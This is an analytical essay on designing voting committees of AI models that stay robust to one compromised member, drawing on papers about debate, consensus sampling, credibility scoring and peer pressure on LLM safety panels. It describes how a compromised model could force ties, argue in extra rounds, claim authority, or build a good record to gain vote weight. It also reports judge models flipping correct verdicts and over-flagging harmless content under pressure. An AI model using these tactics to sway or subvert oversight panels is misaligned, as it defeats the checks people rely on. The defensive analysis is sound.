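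| | Independent errors | Easy and hard questions | Easy and misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Four honest members split evenly | 4.9% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Error rate, all five honest | 0.9% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Error rate, one member always wrong | 5.2% | 10.8% | 10.0% |

If the members' errors are independent, a committee of five with one compromised member makes about half as many mistakes as a single honest model. With a mix of easy and hard questions, the committee does slightly worse than the single model, with an error rate of 10.8% against 10%. With misleading questions, the compromised member adds little to the error rate because the honest members already cause most of the errors.

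A developer therefore can't work out from a pairwise correlation how much power a compromised member has. Chen proves that two groups of models can have the same accuracies and the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their members fail together. Such groups can also differ in how often they split evenly. Suppose four members are each 90% accurate, with an average error correlation of 0.39. If all four are wrong on 4.5% of questions and exactly one is wrong on another 22%, they never split evenly. If all four are wrong on 1.8% and exactly two are wrong on another 16.5%, they split evenly on that 16.5%. A developer has to count the splits directly, on questions like those the committee will face.

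The data from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* contain both kinds of difficulty. The nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and the panel was right on 63.1% of those. It was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items, so all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on 29. Some of the disagreement may reflect the dataset, since the "right" label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed themselves.

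### Discussion before a vote

Some systems respond to a tie by letting the members talk and vote again. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, studied groups of three agents that ran the same Llama 3 model with different expert roles. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed a question for three rounds and then voted. If they tied, they discussed it for another round and voted again, up to a limit of five rounds. Discussions under these rules lasted 3.38 rounds on average, so ties added an average of about 0.4 rounds.

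The researchers compared four ways of voting with three consensus rules, which ended the discussion once more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agreed on an answer. Consensus did better than voting on three tests of knowledge, by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but worse on three tests of reasoning, by 13.2 points.

The results behind the reasoning average vary widely between tests. With the smaller Llama model, voting beat consensus by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but by only 0.2 on general-knowledge questions that need several steps. Consensus did better on reading questions whose answer wasn't in the text. These results don't support a general rule that voting is better for reasoning tasks.

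Approval voting, in which each agent may support any number of answers, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases. The agents often approved every answer, which produced a tie. In a separate test with one to ten rounds of discussion before the vote, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds rose, although it jumped at the tenth.

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus is less open to errors or manipulation by a single agent, because several agents must accept the same statement. But their experiments had no compromised member, and a unanimity rule lets any member block a decision. A compromised member can also exploit a rule that sends ties to another round of discussion. If the two honest members of a committee of three disagree, the compromised member can vote for a third answer to force a tie, then use the extra round to argue for the result it wants.

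### Tests of a bad vote

That extra round would let the compromised member change several other votes besides casting its own, because every honest member would read its argument. Most experiments with bad members either let them both argue and vote, or don't count votes at all.

The plain-vote tests in *The Consensus Trap* (2026) come closest to testing voting on its own. Five copies of one model answered each question separately, and the most common answer won, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Between one and four of the copies received a private instruction favouring a particular wrong answer. The mild version of this instruction was a confident hint, and the strong version was a command. The tests covered five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B, on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and keeping track of objects.

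The last column below shows a second method from the same paper, in which the agents take turns extending a shared piece of reasoning. The program collects five such pieces and takes a vote among their answers. Each figure is the average accuracy over the 30 combinations of model and test.

| Corrupted agents out of five | Plain vote, mild instruction | Plain vote, strong instruction | Shared reasoning, strong instruction |
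|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 13.0% | 42.3% |

Under a plain vote, one or two corrupted agents did limited damage, but three formed a majority. With three corrupted agents, the mild instruction did less harm than the strong one because some models often did not follow it. Llama 3.3 70B almost always followed the strong instruction. When all five copies received it, they got every question wrong on all six tests. With only one corrupted copy, its committee was still right on 91.3% of questions.

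These figures don't show exactly how much one bad vote lowers accuracy. The paper's average for five honest agents in the strong-instruction tests is 89.8%, slightly lower than the 90.7% for a plain vote with one corrupted agent. The honest runs seem to have used the shared-reasoning method, so the two figures aren't comparable. The averages also cover all questions, while a single vote matters only when the honest members split.

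A direct test would collect the honest ballots, pick out the questions on which they split two to two, and recount the vote with each possible fifth ballot. None of the published tests described here does this. The test wouldn't require attacking any model, because the results can be calculated from the honest ballots. The 76 close votes in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* contain all the information needed to run it for that committee.

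### Changing other members' votes

With two corrupted agents under the strong instruction, sharing the reasoning lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 75.3%. Two corrupted agents control two ballots in a plain vote, but when all the agents write together, the corrupted ones contribute to all five pieces of reasoning, and so to all five ballots. Honest agents can also influence the others this way, which is why sharing helped when three agents were corrupted. Under the mild instruction, plain voting and shared reasoning were about equally accurate with one or two corrupted agents.

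*The Consensus Trap* also tested a conventional debate. Each agent wrote a full answer, read all five answers, revised its own and then voted. With one or two corrupted agents and the mild instruction, debate was 5.2 points less accurate than a plain vote, even though it could use twice as much text. Some of this loss may come from discussion itself, since Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more rounds when no agents were corrupted. With three or four corrupted agents, debate was 4.0 points more accurate than a plain vote.

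A single bad agent can do far more harm when another model writes the final answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a "mixture of agents" with seven members. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and the seventh combines these into the final response without a vote. The members were versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral and WizardLM-2.

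The first test used general questions. Its score was the share of responses that a judge model preferred to those of an older GPT-4, adjusted for length. With Llama 3.1 70B writing the final response, the mixture scored 49.2% when all its agents were honest. One deceptive agent reduced this to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using several models.

The second test used hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. In its most severe case, the researchers divided the passage among the agents, and the model that wrote the final answer saw none of it. When all the agents were honest, the system answered 92.8% of questions correctly. One second-layer agent arguing for a wrong answer cut this to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that the final model scored by guessing on its own.

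These drops are much larger than one vote could cause among accurate members. If six independent honest members are each 90% accurate and a seventh always votes wrong, the committee's majority is wrong 1.6% of the time. Wolf and colleagues measured how easily one agent can mislead a writer that depends on it, and chose the reading test to make that dependence strong. Larger models were harder to mislead as final writers, but the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was only slightly more robust than the 70-billion-parameter version.

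### Tests that use Byzantine agents

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz and colleagues tested groups of Qwen3-14B agents that propose numbers until two-thirds of them vote to stop. The researchers added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones and ran each combination 25 times, for up to 50 rounds per run. Even one Byzantine agent made agreement much rarer.

The voting rule alone can't explain why the bad agents did so much harm. With one bad agent among nine, the eight honest agents had more than the six votes needed to stop. With four bad agents, the eight honest ones could still supply all the votes required. So the bad agents must have done their damage mainly by sending numbers and arguments that kept the honest agents from converging or from agreeing to stop.

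Even without any bad agents, the honest agents reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. Telling Qwen3-14B that bad agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much more encouraging results. A group of seven agents reached the right answer with six "malicious" members, but these members were just weaker models. One version grouped a single GPT-4o-mini with six copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, and another grouped a single Llama 3.1 8B with six copies of the older Llama 3 8B. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong.

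Each agent could adopt a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident, and the group chose the answer with the highest average confidence, so it didn't use majority rule either. In one worked example, six agents gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.005 and the seventh gave the right one with 0.656, so the group chose the seventh agent's answer. When the program estimated confidence from the models' internal activity, the group answered all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions correctly.

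When the models stated their own confidence and every agent could communicate with every other, the group was right on nine of the ten mathematics questions but only three of the ten safety questions. The mathematics result is less impressive than it sounds, because 70% of the agents' answers were right before they exchanged any, which means that about four of the six "malicious" agents, on average, must already have been right.

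This experiment tests whether confidence can distinguish a strong model from weak ones. It doesn't test an adversary, who could make the compromised member report complete confidence in a wrong answer. Because the rule compares average confidence, that member's answer would beat those of any number of honest members who were slightly less sure.

### Social pressure

A message can also change honest votes without containing any argument. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open models whether pieces of content from six datasets were safe. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. The panel flagged a piece of content as unsafe if at least four of the six models did.

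Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading a message that appeared to come from six peers. All six peers gave the wrong label in the main test and declined to comment in the comparison test. The researchers wrote the peers' responses, and the panel's members never saw each other's votes.

| Harmless items that were flagged as unsafe | Average model | Panel | Panel, predicted from independent errors |
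|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six wrong peers | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, where the models judged alone, the panel raised more than twice as many false alarms as independent errors would produce, which is another example of shared errors. In the last row, the false alarms came instead from the message, which made each model so likely to flag a harmless item that a majority would have done so even if their remaining errors had been independent. A panel reinforces a mistake that most of its members make, rather than correcting it as it would if only a few made it.

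The models were much easier to push towards caution than away from it. When a model's answer differed from its peers', it switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. The panel's rate of missed harmful items therefore rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. On such a panel, an adversary could block harmless content more easily than get harmful content approved.

Six unanimous peers put much more pressure on a model than one compromised member usually can. In a further test on four of the models, Hu and Qu varied the number of wrong peers. When a model had first judged a harmless item safe, it was about 12 percentage points more likely to switch to "unsafe" with one wrong peer than with none. With six wrong peers, the models switched 96% of the time.

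A single message had more effect when its sender claimed authority. When a supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, the smaller Qwen model reversed 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama reversed 75.8%. Gemma and the larger Qwen did so about a third of the time, and Mistral and OLMo never did. Two of the models that were hard to push towards "safe" with six ordinary peers could therefore be vulnerable to one member who claims seniority.

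Newer models weren't always more resistant to peer pressure. When faced with six wrong peers, GPT-4.1 mini switched its answer on 8 to 20% of harmless items, depending on the dataset, and the later GPT-5.4 mini did so on 12 to 58%. These ranges come from only about 40 items per dataset.

Even one ordinary peer's influence would matter in a small committee. Suppose the compromised member of the running example can message the four honest members before they vote, and each member who would have been right has a 12% chance of switching to the wrong answer. The honest members' accuracy falls from 90% to 79.2%. If they still err independently and the compromised member votes wrong, the committee's error rate on yes-or-no questions rises from 5.2% to 19.3%.

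## How should a committee settle close votes?

In the running example, the most accurate policy is to accept an answer only when at least four of the five members agree, and to send every other question to a separate check. That check must be out of the adversary's reach and perform well on disputed questions. A developer without such a check has to choose between more wrong answers and more unanswered questions.

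### Majority, quorum or a separate check

If a committee of five requires four members to agree, the winning answer would still have a majority if one bad vote were switched. The table shows what happens on yes-or-no questions when the compromised member always votes wrong.

| Honest members who are right | Share of questions | Simple majority | Quorum of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.61% | Right | Right |
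| 3 | 29.16% | Right | No answer |
| 2 | 4.86% | Wrong | No answer |
| 0 or 1 | 0.37% | Wrong | Wrong |

Simple majority gives the wrong answer on 4.86% + 0.37% = 5.2% of questions. The quorum gives the wrong answer on only 0.37%, but it leaves 29.16% + 4.86% = 34.0% unanswered. Deciding those questions by coin flip gets half of them wrong and raises the error rate to 0.37% + 17.01% = 17.4%. Deciding them with a separate check that is 99% accurate adds only 0.34 percentage points, for a total error rate of about 0.7%.

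The coin does so badly because the majority was right on six out of seven of the unanswered questions. In those, three honest members were right and the compromised member had cut their lead to one vote. A separate check therefore beats simple majority only if it is right on more than six-sevenths of the unanswered questions, or about 86%.

The quorum prevents wrong answers on 4.86% of questions but leaves 34.02% unanswered, which is seven times as many. It is therefore better than simple majority when a wrong answer is more than seven times as bad as no answer. For example, if a wrong answer costs $100 and an unanswered question costs $10 in staff time, simple majority costs an average of $5.23 per question and the quorum costs $3.77.

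For honest members with accuracy p, the break-even value of c is

1 + 2p / (3(1 − p)).

If the honest members are each 80% accurate, the quorum is worth using only when a wrong answer is more than 3.7 times as bad as no answer. At 95% accuracy, the threshold rises to 13.7. More accurate members split three to one more often relative to two to two, so the quorum rejects more right answers for each wrong one it stops.

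The 0.7% figure depends on the check being 99% accurate on the questions that miss the quorum. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, 64% of these are hard, compared with 20% of all questions. If the check is another model like the honest members, it is right on only 73% of the questions it receives. The system's error rate is then 9.3%, only slightly better than simple majority's 10.8%. A different kind of check, such as running the code or asking an expert, is more useful.

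A compromised member also increases the number of questions that need checking. If all five members were honest, 8.1% of questions would miss the quorum. One member that always votes wrong raises this to 34.0%, so a team of human reviewers would have about four times as many cases.

### Quorums with real models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how well a quorum works when no member is compromised. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solved the same problems separately. On 500 competition mathematics problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were right. Accepting three matching answers out of four raised the share of problems answered to 94% and lowered accuracy to 98.5%. But on graduate science questions, even unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models shared some misconceptions, which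 no quorum can detect.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* tested stricter voting thresholds on 500 heart-surgery reports, using a committee of Llama 3 8B copies. Among the answers the committee gave, the share that were correct rose from 85% to 94% for one heart-valve problem and from 70% to 93% for another. The paper also proves that a stricter threshold can never increase the number of questions a committee answers correctly, because it only withholds answers.

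Liu also tried to reduce the number of model calls by asking two models first and bringing in the other two only if they disagreed. On the competition problems, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem. But if one of the first two models is compromised, the pair agrees on a wrong answer whenever the honest model errs. In the running example, this happens on 10% of yes-or-no questions, nearly twice the error rate of simple majority.

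### When is a fixed default safe?

A committee can also answer "no" whenever the "yes" votes fall short of the quorum. If the right answer is "no", the compromised member then needs three honest members to make mistakes to get a "yes", and the error rate is 0.37%. If the right answer is "yes", a mistake by one honest member is enough to block it, and the error rate is 34.4%. As with ties in a committee of four, the default makes one kind of attack harder and the other easier.

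The default is safe when the adversary gains nothing from it and it does little harm. Suppose a committee decides whether to delete old files, and the default is to keep them. An adversary that wants to destroy the files needs three honest members to be wrong, and keeping a useless file does almost no harm. But suppose the committee decides whether to stop a suspicious payment, and the default is to let it through. A thief who controls one member can have it vote against stopping the payment, and then needs only one honest member to be fooled.

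If the adversary may attack in either direction, whether the default is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with simple majority, requiring four votes for "yes" lowers the error rate by 4.86 percentage points on questions whose right answer is "no", but raises it by 29.16 points, six times as much, on questions whose right answer is "yes". If the two kinds of question are equally common, the default is worthwhile only if a false "yes" does more than six times as much harm as a false "no". If "no" is the right answer to only one question in ten, a false "yes" must do more than 54 times as much harm.

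### Taking the median of ordered options

When the options have a natural order, such as severity ratings from 1 to 5, a committee can return the median of its members' answers.

In a committee of three, one compromised member cannot move the median outside the range of the two honest reports. Suppose the honest members report 2 and 3. If the compromised member reports 5, the median is 3, and if it reports 1, the median is 2. In general, a third report below both honest reports makes the lower one the median, a report above both makes the higher one the median, and a report between them is itself the median. Under plurality, reports of 2, 3 and 5 would tie, and a tiebreak that favours high ratings would pick 5.

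The median is also strategyproof for members whose preferences have a single peak. Such a member has one favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose its favourite is above the median. If it reports any other value above the median, the median doesn't change. If it reports a lower value, the median stays the same or moves further from the member's favourite. The same argument works in reverse for a member whose favourite is below the median, and a member whose favourite is the median already gets its favourite.

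Strategyproofness alone wouldn't protect the committee. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that always choosing the lowest report is also strategyproof. Under that rule, a compromised member could force a rating of 1 on every question.

*Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states a theorem by Moulin that covers both rules. It applies to rules that treat voters alike and never pick an option when there is another that every voter prefers. With single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed values. For three members and a scale from 1 to 5, fixed values of 1 and 5 give the ordinary median, while two fixed values of 1 give the lowest report.

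The median doesn't help on yes-or-no questions, where it is the same as the majority. If the honest members report 1 and 5, the compromised member can set the median to any rating on the scale. If both honest members rate a danger too low, the median is too low as well.

### Consensus sampling

Voting on programs, images or long texts is difficult because two honest models almost never produce identical ones. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) compare probabilities instead. Many generative models can calculate how likely they were to produce a given output, even one that another model produced. An output that only one model was likely to produce may be unsafe, even if it looks harmless.

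The developer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe out of a total of k, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. The program picks a model at random and has it produce an output.
2. Every model calculates its own probability of producing that output.
3. The program averages the s lowest probabilities, divides by the average of all k, and accepts the output with the resulting probability.

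If the program rejects all R outputs, it gives no answer. Suppose two of three models are safe. If all three give an output the same probability, the program always accepts it. If the compromised model gives an output a probability of 30% and the safe models each give it 0.01%, the program accepts it about one time in 1,000.

The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each attempt, the chance of drawing a particular output times the chance of accepting it equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output. This can't be more than the average among the s safest models, and making R attempts multiplies the risk by at most R. The developer doesn't need to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe.

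With this guarantee, the program gives no answer more often when the safe models rarely produce the same outputs. The overlap between two safe models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 20%, the chance of no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9 to the power R, or 35% after ten attempts. More attempts reduce that chance but raise the limit on risk. For long texts, the overlap may be so small that the program almost never answers.

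Kalai and colleagues ran a small test with the image model Janus-Pro-7B, in which one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one across 30 prompts. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four. The hostile source was easy to catch because it gave its own picture a probability of 100% and every alternative zero.

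The method is a poor choice for ordinary mistakes. Suppose each honest member of the running example gives the right answer a probability of 90% on every yes-or-no question, and the compromised member gives it zero. With s = 4 and one attempt, the program returns the wrong answer 10% of the time and no answer 22.5% of the time. Simple majority produces fewer wrong answers and fewer missing ones. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) explained that the guarantee means little if models produce harmful output 5% of the time, because multiplying that by ten leaves almost no protection. But if each safe model would plant a hidden flaw in only one program in a million, the risk with four attempts is at most four in a million.

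*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often. In its simulations, with just under half of the models unsafe, the method gave no answer 72% of the time, and 83% when the unsafe models colluded. The paper's variant always answers, and it returned a safe model's output 83% of the time, or 68% under collusion, compared with 20% and 1% for consensus sampling.

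But the variant, which always answers, returned an unsafe model's output the remaining 17% of the time, compared with about 8% for the original. The variant is therefore better only for users who can't wait for an answer.

### Giving more weight to members with good records

A committee could give more weight to members that have done well in the past. If members err independently and the program knows their accuracies, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best weight on a two-option question is

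ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the member's accuracy. A member that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60.

These weights help an adversary that is willing to wait. If the compromised member votes correctly until it has a 99% record, its weight reaches 4.60. When the honest members split three to one, the majority leads by two weights of about 2.20, or 4.39 in total, so the compromised member can overturn it. It can now cause a wrong answer whenever at least one honest member errs, which is 34.4% of questions instead of 5.2%. Its score would fall only after it had changed the result.

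Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, learn such scores as the system runs. Each agent starts with the same score, for example 0.5. After each question, a judge model rates the final answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed. The program then multiplies each agent's score by

1 + η × contribution × rating,

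where η sets how fast the scores change. An agent that contributes heavily to bad answers gradually loses influence.

In the main tests, three of five agents were adversarial, and a coordinating model wrote the final answer. On school mathematics problems, showing the coordinator the scores raised accuracy from 23% to 42% with Llama 3.2 agents and from 65% to 75.5% with Qwen2.5 agents. A plain majority vote did better still on these problems. The researchers think this was because the judge, GPT-4o mini, made too many mistakes working out which agent had contributed what. Replacing the judge with a much weaker model cut the best result by 54%.

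These adversaries followed simple instructions to mislead, and some later switched to the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that some of those that switched did so to avoid exposure, and acknowledge that more sophisticated adversaries might escape the scoring altogether. The researchers also ask whether a system with a strong enough judge needs the other agents.

Scores are still useful for finding members that are simply weak or broken. A developer can limit the danger by keeping the weights close together. In a committee of five, if every weight is less than 1.5 times every other, any three members that agree outvote the other two. The compromised member then decides the vote only when the other four split evenly.

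### Scoring answers without a leader

In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A bad leader can waste a round, and a mediocre proposal can pass even when a better answer exists. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents DecentLLMs, which has no leader. Worker models write answers separately, and evaluator models score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. For each answer, the program takes the geometric median of the evaluators' scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It returns the answer with the highest result.

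DecentLLMs got 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority quorum. The comparison favours DecentLLMs, because the other two scores are based on the assumption that the leader proposed a mediocre answer (in a group of nine workers, the fourth- and fifth-best, respectively). The experiment didn't compare DecentLLMs with an ordinary vote on the workers' answers.

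DecentLLMs also took about 221 seconds to reach agreement regardless of how many agents were bad, while the leader-based designs took longer with each consecutive bad leader. In a test on one question, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer when six of 14 evaluators were bad, but chose the bad worker's answer when seven of 15 were. Honest evaluators could easily spot that answer because the bad worker had inserted advertisements and changed numbers. Jo and Park note that the method could be more vulnerable if honest evaluators disagreed more.

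One compromised evaluator can decide close scores just as it can decide close votes. Suppose four honest evaluators score answer A at 80, 84, 86 and 90, and answer B at 79, 83, 87 and 89. The geometric median of single numbers is the ordinary median. If the compromised evaluator gives A 0 and B 100, the medians are 84 for A and 87 for B, so B wins. If it swaps those scores, A wins by 86 to 83. The median limits how far one evaluator can move each combined score, but when the scores are this close, a small move can change the winner.

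### Sealed ballots

A program can keep ballots sealed by asking each member separately, without showing it the others' answers. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) does this in simulated negotiations, where each agent sees the history of earlier rounds but no votes from the current one.

Members that don't trust a central program can seal their votes with cryptography. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a scheme for auctions in which each bidder submits a single hash of its bid combined with a random number, then reveals the bid and the number after bidding closes. A bidder can't change its bid after submitting the hash, because the two would no longer match. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) encrypts ballots so that they open at a set time. It proves that, until then, an attacker who has narrowed an honest voter's ballot down to two possibilities can't tell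 which one the voter submitted. The attacker may still be able to copy a sealed ballot without reading it.

Sealing ballots helps most by stopping members from influencing each other. In the earlier example, the compromised member could message the honest members before they voted, and the error rate was 19.3%. With sealed ballots and no discussion, it returns to 5.2%. Sealing can't lower it further on yes-or-no questions, because the compromised member can vote wrong every time without seeing the other votes.

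When a question has more than two options, sealing the ballots also makes the adversary guess which wrong answer to vote for. Suppose the honest votes are A, A, B and C, where A is right and the question has ten wrong answers. The adversary can tie the vote by matching B or C, but a random wrong vote does that only one time in five. An adversary with its own copies of the honest models will guess much better. If members reveal their ballots one by one, the compromised member can also wait until last and refuse to open its own, which leaves the vote tied if the others are evenly split.

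### Larger and more varied committees

Adding honest members makes even splits rarer and a quorum more practical. The table assumes one member always votes wrong, honest members are 90% accurate, and a strict rule requires a lead of at least two votes.

| Members | Majority: wrong | Strict rule: wrong | Strict rule: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.37% | 34.0% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 11.3% |
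| 9 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 3.8% |

The developer should keep the required lead fixed as the committee grows. Requiring unanimity instead raises the required lead with each added member, so larger committees answer less often. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found this with groups of two, five and ten image classifiers.

Shared errors limit how much extra members can improve a committee's accuracy. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each member's performance on a question as a score that depends partly on a factor common to all members. If members are 90% accurate and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, its formula gives a majority vote an error rate of about 3.5%, however many members join. A single compromised vote hardly matters in a large committee, but the honest members' shared mistakes remain.

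More varied members can help because their errors are less correlated. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. The drop from one family to several was small, as earlier studies also found. On 30 hard competition problems, four different models reached 70.0% accuracy with one answer each, while a vote among 32 answers from one model reached 43.3%.

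Variety also makes it more likely that only one member is compromised, since an attack on one model may fail on another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that committees make model judges more resistant to prompt injection. But each new supplier gives an adversary another target. Variety also doesn't necessarily make close votes rarer, because members that stop making the same mistake may start to disagree.

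### Logging one-vote results

A program can record every result that a single changed ballot would have reversed, along with each member's vote. With two options and five members, these are the three-two votes. With more options, the program can find them by switching each ballot in turn to every other option and recounting.

The number of close votes is an unreliable sign of a compromised member. If all five members are honest, 8.1% of yes-or-no questions end three to two. A compromised member that always votes wrong raises this share to 34.0%, which a developer would notice. But one that votes wrong only when the four honest members are evenly split lowers the share to 5.2%, because it votes correctly on everything else.

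Checking whether the logged answers were right is a much better test. In an honest committee, 90% of the three-two results are right, while with the careful adversary all of them are wrong. The compromised member is also on the winning side in 93% of those votes, compared with 52% for each honest member. Ten checked results would normally be enough to reveal a problem, and a committee would produce that many in about 190 questions. A log can't prevent the first wrong decisions, and an adversary that targets only one question may leave only one entry in it.
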